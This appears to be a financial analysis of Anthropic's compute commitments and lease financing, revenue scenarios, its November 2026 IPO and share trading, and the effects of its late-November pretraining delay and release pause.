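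Under the plan, Anthropic commits to buildings first, because they take longest, and chooses most of the chips later. It already runs Claude on four families of chips, from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, so it can fill a finished building with whichever is the best value at the time. This gives it some protection against being stuck with old hardware.

Anthropic also wants to depend less on Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Forlini quoted its warning that these suppliers, which also compete with it, could "prioritize their own compute needs". They can also learn about Anthropic's business from the capacity it orders. Anthropic gains more control but takes on risks that a cloud company would otherwise carry, such as a site standing partly empty.

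Other companies still provide most of the money up front. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* describes how this works for TPU systems drawing more than a gigawatt of power, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces:

1. Anthropic commits to lease the systems for five years.
2. A company set up for the purpose, AI XPV Platform, borrows $34.5 billion from investors led by funds that Apollo manages.
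3. It buys the equipment with that money and leases it to Anthropic.
4. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and repay the debt.

The chip company Broadcom supports $30 billion of the debt, which lowered the interest rate. Lenders accepted Anthropic's credit without that support for the other $4.5 billion. Epoch AI reasonably took this as a sign that investors were willing to bear more direct exposure to Anthropic, though only for 13% of the debt.

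This kind of financing explains why Anthropic could sign such large contracts while spending only $482 million on equipment. It will also make free cash flow a less useful measure. GAAP treats many equipment leases, called finance leases, roughly like purchases made with a loan. Repayments of that loan count as financing, not as operating cash flow or capital spending, so the usual calculation of free cash flow leaves them out. If Anthropic's chip leases are finance leases, it could report positive free cash flow while its cash balance shrinks. Its adjusted operating income would also be higher, because interest on the leases is deducted after operating income is calculated.

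The longest contracts are for power. According to Global Data Center Hub, some power and data center agreements run for 20 years, with annual price increases. Some planned sites will have their own gas-fired generators, and Anthropic will pay for the fuel, with no cap on the cost. It has also guaranteed up to $500 million of one data center company's power purchases, and publicly promised to cover any increase its data centers cause in consumers' electricity prices.

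A 20-year power contract will outlast several generations of chips. Global Data Center Hub argued that a lender can fall back on the chips if a chip lease fails, while a gas plant built for Anthropic has no similar fallback. That seems a little too strong, since another AI company might well want a site with power already connected. But Anthropic would most need to give up the site in a general slump, when other companies would be least likely to take it.

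### Customers who can leave

About $13.1 billion of first-half revenue, or 80%, came from usage-based charges, and many of the customers who pay them can cut their usage or end their contracts with little or no notice. Kahn found that customers had contracted for $10.8 billion of services that Anthropic had not yet delivered. That amount would cover about 15% of the payments due in the twelve months from October 2026, and just over 1% of all the commitments.

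A fall in sales would hurt Anthropic more than it would hurt a company that rented all its compute by the hour, because that company's compute bill would fall too, while Anthropic would still owe its minimum payments. A price war would have much the same effect as losing customers. If Anthropic had to cut its prices by 20% and usage stayed the same, its revenue would fall by 20% and its compute bill would stay the same.

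Anthropic is trying to reduce the mismatch by offering lower token prices to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. The discounts make revenue more secure but reduce its size, and the contracts will take a long time to narrow the mismatch much. If customers' commitments grew tenfold from June's level, to $108 billion, they would still be less than the minimum payments to Amazon alone.

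### If revenue doubles, stays flat or falls

At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic's commitments equal about 13 years of revenue:

$900.9 billion / $67.8 billion ≈ 13.3

This ratio is a poor guide to whether Anthropic can pay, because half of the money falls due in the first four and a quarter years, from October 2026 to the end of 2030. The next table covers that period. It assumes that revenue changes at once and then stays level, and that Anthropic buys no compute beyond its contracts. It also assumes that other running costs, excluding stock pay and charitable gifts, stay at the third quarter's level of about $4.6 billion a quarter.

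| $ billion | Revenue doubles | Revenue stays flat | Revenue falls by a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue per year | 136 | 68 | 51 |
| *All commitments, in years of revenue* | *6.6* | *13.3* | *17.7* |
| Revenue to the end of 2030 | 576 | 288 | 216 |
| Commitments falling due | −452 | −452 | −452 |
| Other running costs | −79 | −79 | −79 |
| *Cash gained or used* | *45* | *−243* | *−315* |

If revenue stayed flat, Anthropic would use up almost exactly the $250 billion it had after the share sale. Without the share sale, it would run out of money in 2029. If revenue fell by a quarter, the $250 billion would last only until about spring 2030, and Anthropic would have to raise more from investors soon after its revenue had fallen.

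Doubling revenue would barely be enough. The whole $45 billion surplus comes from the first twelve months. From October 2027 the company would only break even, and in practice it would probably lose some money, since payments to partners rise with sales. Compute took 58% of revenue in the third quarter, according to Makhana Mornings' *Anthropic results put compute contracts in focus* (2026). To keep the commitments at that share, Anthropic would need about $200 billion of revenue a year, three times the third-quarter rate.

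Tripling is more plausible for Anthropic than for almost any other company of its size, because its quarterly revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026. October's run rate of $80 billion was already 18% above the flat case. The growth investors expected in September would comfortably cover the payments. But Anthropic expects its growth rate to decline, and growth had already slowed in the third quarter.

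The Financial Times applied a much harsher test, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Set $602 Billion Revenue Test* (2026). It assumed that Anthropic should earn 20% after tax on its commitments, or about $180 billion, which would take $602 billion of revenue if the company keeps about 30% of its sales as profit. This seems too demanding because it treats the whole $900.9 billion as money already invested. Much of that sum is for rent, electricity and cloud service that Anthropic will pay for as it uses them over almost two decades, and a company does not need to earn a return on rent it has yet to pay. The $602 billion is better read as a guide to how ambitious the contracts are than as the revenue Anthropic needs to stay solvent.

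### Lower costs against a dangerous slowdown

One argument for long contracts is that the price of short-term capacity helped push up Anthropic's compute bill by 77% in the third quarter, by Sean's calculation. Anthropic also wrote in the prospectus that customers had consistently wanted more compute than it had, and that it had underestimated its needs in the past.

Long contracts can be cheaper even if Anthropic wastes some of the compute it buys. Suppose short-term compute costs 25% more than the same capacity under a long contract (the percentage is invented). A company that leaves a fifth of its long-term capacity idle then pays 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 times the contract price for the part it uses, the same as the short-term price. If less than a fifth sits idle, the long contract is cheaper.

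The weakness in this argument is that the short-term price will not stay the same. If demand is weak across the industry, chips stand idle and short-term compute becomes cheap. Although long contracts protect Anthropic against a shortage, competitors with fewer commitments could then rent the same capacity for less and undercut its prices. Newer chips could have a similar effect if they produce more tokens per dollar than those Anthropic leased for five years.

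Amodei described this dilemma at the New York Times's DealBook Summit in December 2025. A company that orders too little compute loses customers to rivals, but if it orders too much, it may not be able to pay. He said Anthropic planned around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, one it expected to beat about nine times out of ten.

The rule is cautious if the forecasts behind it are good, but it still accepts a one-in-ten chance of falling short. He stated it when commitments were about an eighth of their November 2026 level. It may still hold, since revenue has also grown a lot. But if revenue stayed at the third-quarter rate, the commitments would use up almost all of Anthropic's cash by 2030, so its 10th-percentile scenario must now include much more growth or more money from investors.

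Anthropic's suppliers would have reasons to compromise before a slowdown bankrupted it. By Sean's calculation, Amazon's $110 billion contract with Anthropic equals about 19% of the $578 billion order backlog that Amazon's cloud business had on September 30. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also own stakes in Anthropic, and they might rather stretch out the payments than lose both a customer and an investment. The lenders behind the chip leases have less to gain from waiting, because they have a claim on the equipment and would not share in Anthropic's profits if it recovered.

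## The November share sale and investors' verdict

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 on November 18, above the $70 to $78 range at which it had marketed them. Investors paid the higher price even though they had had 16 days to study the third-quarter accounts, which showed a $567 million operating loss. *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn* (Dina, 2026) put the company's value at that price at about $1.49 trillion on a fully diluted basis, which counts both issued shares and those that staff and other holders may still receive.

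By the Sunday before pricing, orders had reached almost seven times the number of shares on offer. That probably overstates demand, because investors in a popular sale often order more shares than they want, expecting the banks to cut their orders. But demand was strong enough for Anthropic to raise both the price and the number of shares.

### How much the sale raised

Published totals ranged from $68 billion to $119.5 billion because they included different shares. Anthropic resolved the discrepancy on November 20, when it announced that the sale had closed.

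| Shares counted | Number, million | Amount at $83 each, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Offered in the November 17 filing | 825 | 68.5 |
| Sold at pricing | 980 | 81.3 |
| *Sold in all, with the underwriters' option* | *1,127* | *93.5* |
| Sold by Anthropic itself | 1,103 | 91.6 |
| Sold in all, plus the private placement | 1,440 | 119.5 |

The IPO raised $93.5 billion, including shares sold through the underwriters' option. The underwriters, the banks that ran the sale, could buy another 147 million shares at the offer price, and they used the option in full. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) gave $81.3 billion, the correct total before the option.

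Part of the money went to Anthropic's seven co-founders, who sold 23.6 million shares for $1.96 billion. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*, reported that Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, each sold more than $280 million of stock, about a seventh of the co-founders' total.

SpaceX had set the previous record in June. Its final prospectus, cited by AllMind, gave $75.0 billion before the underwriters' option and $86.25 billion with it. Reuters' *Anthropic breaks below US$83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026) put SpaceX's total at $85.7 billion, perhaps because the banks did not use all of their option. Anthropic's sale was larger both without the option ($81.3 billion) and with it ($93.5 billion), but SpaceX had the higher valuation at listing, at $1.77 trillion.

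The private placement was a separate sale of $26.0 billion of shares, at the same price, to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. These companies supply computing capacity, chips or related parts, so they benefit when Anthropic has more money to spend on compute. Their purchases are therefore weaker evidence of confidence in Anthropic's profits than purchases by investors that don't benefit from its spending.

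The share sale eased the worries about cash in September far more than the profit could. Anthropic raised $117.6 billion for itself in November, about 48 times its third-quarter adjusted operating income.

### What buyers paid for

The simplest way to judge the price is to compare it with the third quarter's results multiplied by four:

$1,490 billion / (4 × $16.956 billion) ≈ 22 times revenue

$1,490 billion / (4 × $2.46 billion) ≈ 151 times adjusted operating income

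The revenue multiple depends heavily on the period used. Dina calculated a multiple of about 40 on the past twelve months' sales, which include the much smaller quarters before Anthropic's growth in the spring. On October's run rate of $80 billion, the multiple is about 19.

The profit multiple depends on which costs are included. If stock pay counts as a cost and only the charitable contributions are added back, the price was about 267 times annualized profit. Under GAAP there is no meaningful multiple, because Anthropic had an operating loss for the quarter.

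Current profit can justify only a small part of the price. In August, the average Nasdaq 100 company traded at 25 times its expected earnings. At that ratio, Anthropic's annualized adjusted operating income would be worth about $246 billion. Even this is generous, because adjusted operating income leaves out interest, tax and stock pay, which are deducted from earnings. The company also had about $250 billion of cash and short-term investments after the sale. The remaining $1 trillion or so, two-thirds of the valuation, makes sense only if profits grow a great deal.

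The valuation was a quarter below the $2 trillion discussed in September. A fall in the stock market probably caused part of the shortfall. According to Dina, the Nasdaq 100 had fallen 13% since its peak in early October, and the same fall would reduce $2 trillion to $1.74 trillion. On that rough estimate, the market accounts for about half of the difference. Slower growth and the size of the compute commitments could explain some of the rest. However, the $2 trillion was never a firm price, and the company had reason to encourage high expectations.

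### Trading up to early December

The shares opened on Nasdaq at $111.50 on November 19 and reached $114.99, according to CBS News. They fell to about $97 within about half an hour and closed at $97.17, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). The Nasdaq Composite fell 2.3% that day.

The table shows the company valuations implied by later share prices. It assumes the fully diluted share count stayed at about 17.95 billion, the figure implied by the $1.49 trillion valuation.

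| Price | Per share | Fully diluted value, $ trillion | Times annualized third-quarter revenue | Times annualized adjusted operating income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer, November 18 | $83.00 | 1.49 | 22 | 151 |
| Close, November 19 | $97.17 | 1.74 | 26 | 177 |
| Close, November 24 | $81.91 | 1.47 | 22 | 149 |
| Close, November 30 | $106.45 | 1.91 | 28 | 194 |
| Close, December 3 | about $121 | 2.17 | 32 | 221 |

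On November 23 Anthropic's shares missed a rally in AI stocks that followed Jensen Huang's return as chief executive of Nvidia. The next day they fell as low as $75.61 and closed below the offer price. *Anthropic Shares Sink Below $83 IPO Price* (Faisal, 2026) gave the company's market value at that low as $999.5 billion. The fully diluted value was still about $1.36 trillion, presumably because it included shares that Anthropic had not yet issued. Headlines that mixed the two measures could make the fall from $2 trillion look much worse than it was.

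The shares recovered just as quickly. They rose 11% on November 27 and 16% on November 30, when they closed above $100 for the first time, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). On December 3 they rose another 8.3% to a record close, 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨8.3%，收于历史新高* (2026) reported. That close valued Anthropic at more than the $2 trillion it had hoped for.

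On December 4 the shares reached $124.17 and then dropped to $114.44, all within 17 minutes of the market's opening, according to 钛媒体's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌，跌幅扩大至5.5%*.

### What analysts and fund managers said

Anthropic's announcement lists 22 banks that worked on the sale, led by Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley. Underwriters earn fees from a listing, so they have a reason to speak well of it. Their analysts usually wait about 25 days before publishing research on a newly listed company, which would put their first reports in mid-December.

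The first broker recommendations came from Canaccord, Oppenheimer and Wedbush, none of which appears among the underwriters. Dina reported that all three began coverage with positive views and price targets of up to $150. They are more independent than Goldman Sachs would be, although brokers can also hope to win a company's business later. A price of $150 would value Anthropic at about $2.7 trillion, or 274 times its annualized adjusted operating income, so the highest target depends on much larger future profits.

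Peter Andersen, who runs the investment firm Andersen Capital Management, told Reuters that the shares had probably been overpriced, like those of most newly listed companies, and that the market was now finding the real price. Fiona Cincotta of the brokerage StoneX said a slowdown in data center construction, which is outside Anthropic's control, could limit how fast the company develops. Reuters also described concern that rising interest rates would make computing infrastructure more expensive. This matters for Anthropic because other companies borrow much of the money for its computing capacity.

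Bob O'Donnell of TECHnalysis Research called the listing a critical step in reassuring the market about AI's potential, but "really just the beginning" (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). CBS News quoted the view that the first day's swings were unsurprising because opinions about Anthropic's profitability differed so widely.

That last comment is the closest to the dispute over profit, but it leaves open which measure investors should use. Andersen objected to the price, and Cincotta's objection was about growth. Both could accept that Anthropic made an adjusted profit in the third quarter and still think the shares too expensive or too risky.

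### The price as a verdict on the profit claim

The share price is poor evidence of how investors judged the September claim. The shares fell by more than a third from the first day's high to a low of $73.85 the following week, then rose about two-thirds from that low by December 4. Anthropic published no new quarterly results in those two weeks, so news about its adjusted operating income did not cause the swings.

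Pricing above the range is somewhat better evidence. The buyers could see the operating loss and still paid more than $78 in a falling market, so the loss did not put them off. They may have accepted Anthropic's argument for setting aside stock pay and donations, but the high multiples make it seem more likely that they cared little about one quarter's profit on any measure.

Scarcity probably helped too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Semafor that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply, according to Stan. Altman has an interest in saying so, since OpenAI plans its own listing in 2027, but Anthropic sold the public only 1.127 billion shares, about 6% of the fully diluted total, which supports his claim. Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the offering for individual investors, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026).

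Index funds, which buy whatever shares are in an index without judging the accounts, add to demand. Reuters cited an estimate by the analytics firm Intropic that such funds could buy up to 30% of the offered shares by the end of the year. At the offer price, 30% would cost about $28 billion. Anthropic will join the Nasdaq 100 on December 21, and the German article *IPO-Absturz vergessen* (2026) suggested this could push the shares higher still.

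The supply of shares for sale will increase when lock-ups expire. These agreements stop staff and early investors from selling for a set period after a listing. The price will then depend on many more holders, including people who know the business well and may want to sell for reasons unrelated to its results. *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week* (Moadel, 2026) lists insider sales and the end of lock-ups as risks to the price.

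### The delay and the release pause of November 30

In its prospectus, Anthropic had asked buyers "not to think of your purchase in purely transactional terms". Shareholders saw an example of what this could mean within two weeks, when Amodei announced on November 30 that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behavior matches human values and intentions. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay.

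Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models, its most advanced, so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) linked the day's jump in the shares to this news. Investors may have welcomed it, but other causes are hard to rule out. The shares had risen 11% in the previous session, before the announcement. MSCI, whose indexes many funds follow, was adding Anthropic to its global standard indexes at the close on November 30, which gave those funds a reason to buy that day.

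Neither Anthropic nor the analysts who follow it appear to have published an estimate of the effect on fourth-quarter revenue or costs. The effect on revenue is probably small. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, noted that current models remain available, and revenue at October's run rate alone would total about $20 billion over a full quarter. A model that began pretraining in November would also probably not have earned much by December 31. The release pause could reduce sales if Anthropic had another model ready to launch that month.

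Costs are less certain. If the pretraining run would have taken a fifth of Anthropic's compute (an invented share), six weeks of that capacity would cost roughly $0.9 billion, based on the third quarter's compute expense of about $10 billion. Because of its commitments, Anthropic could save that money mainly by buying less short-term compute. Otherwise, it would have spare chips to use.

Serving customers would be the most profitable use of the compute. If each dollar of revenue costs less than 20 cents to serve, $0.9 billion of compute could support more than $4.5 billion of sales. That much unmet demand may not exist, and researchers may want the chips for their own work. According to Rojas, Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees to alignment and other safety work, but this does not reduce costs because they remain on the payroll.

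Any saving in the fourth quarter would be mostly temporary, because Anthropic still plans to train the model from January. The larger financial risk is that Anthropic falls behind. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If rivals release better models in the meantime, Anthropic's usage-based customers can move their work quickly, and the lost revenue would appear mainly in 2027.
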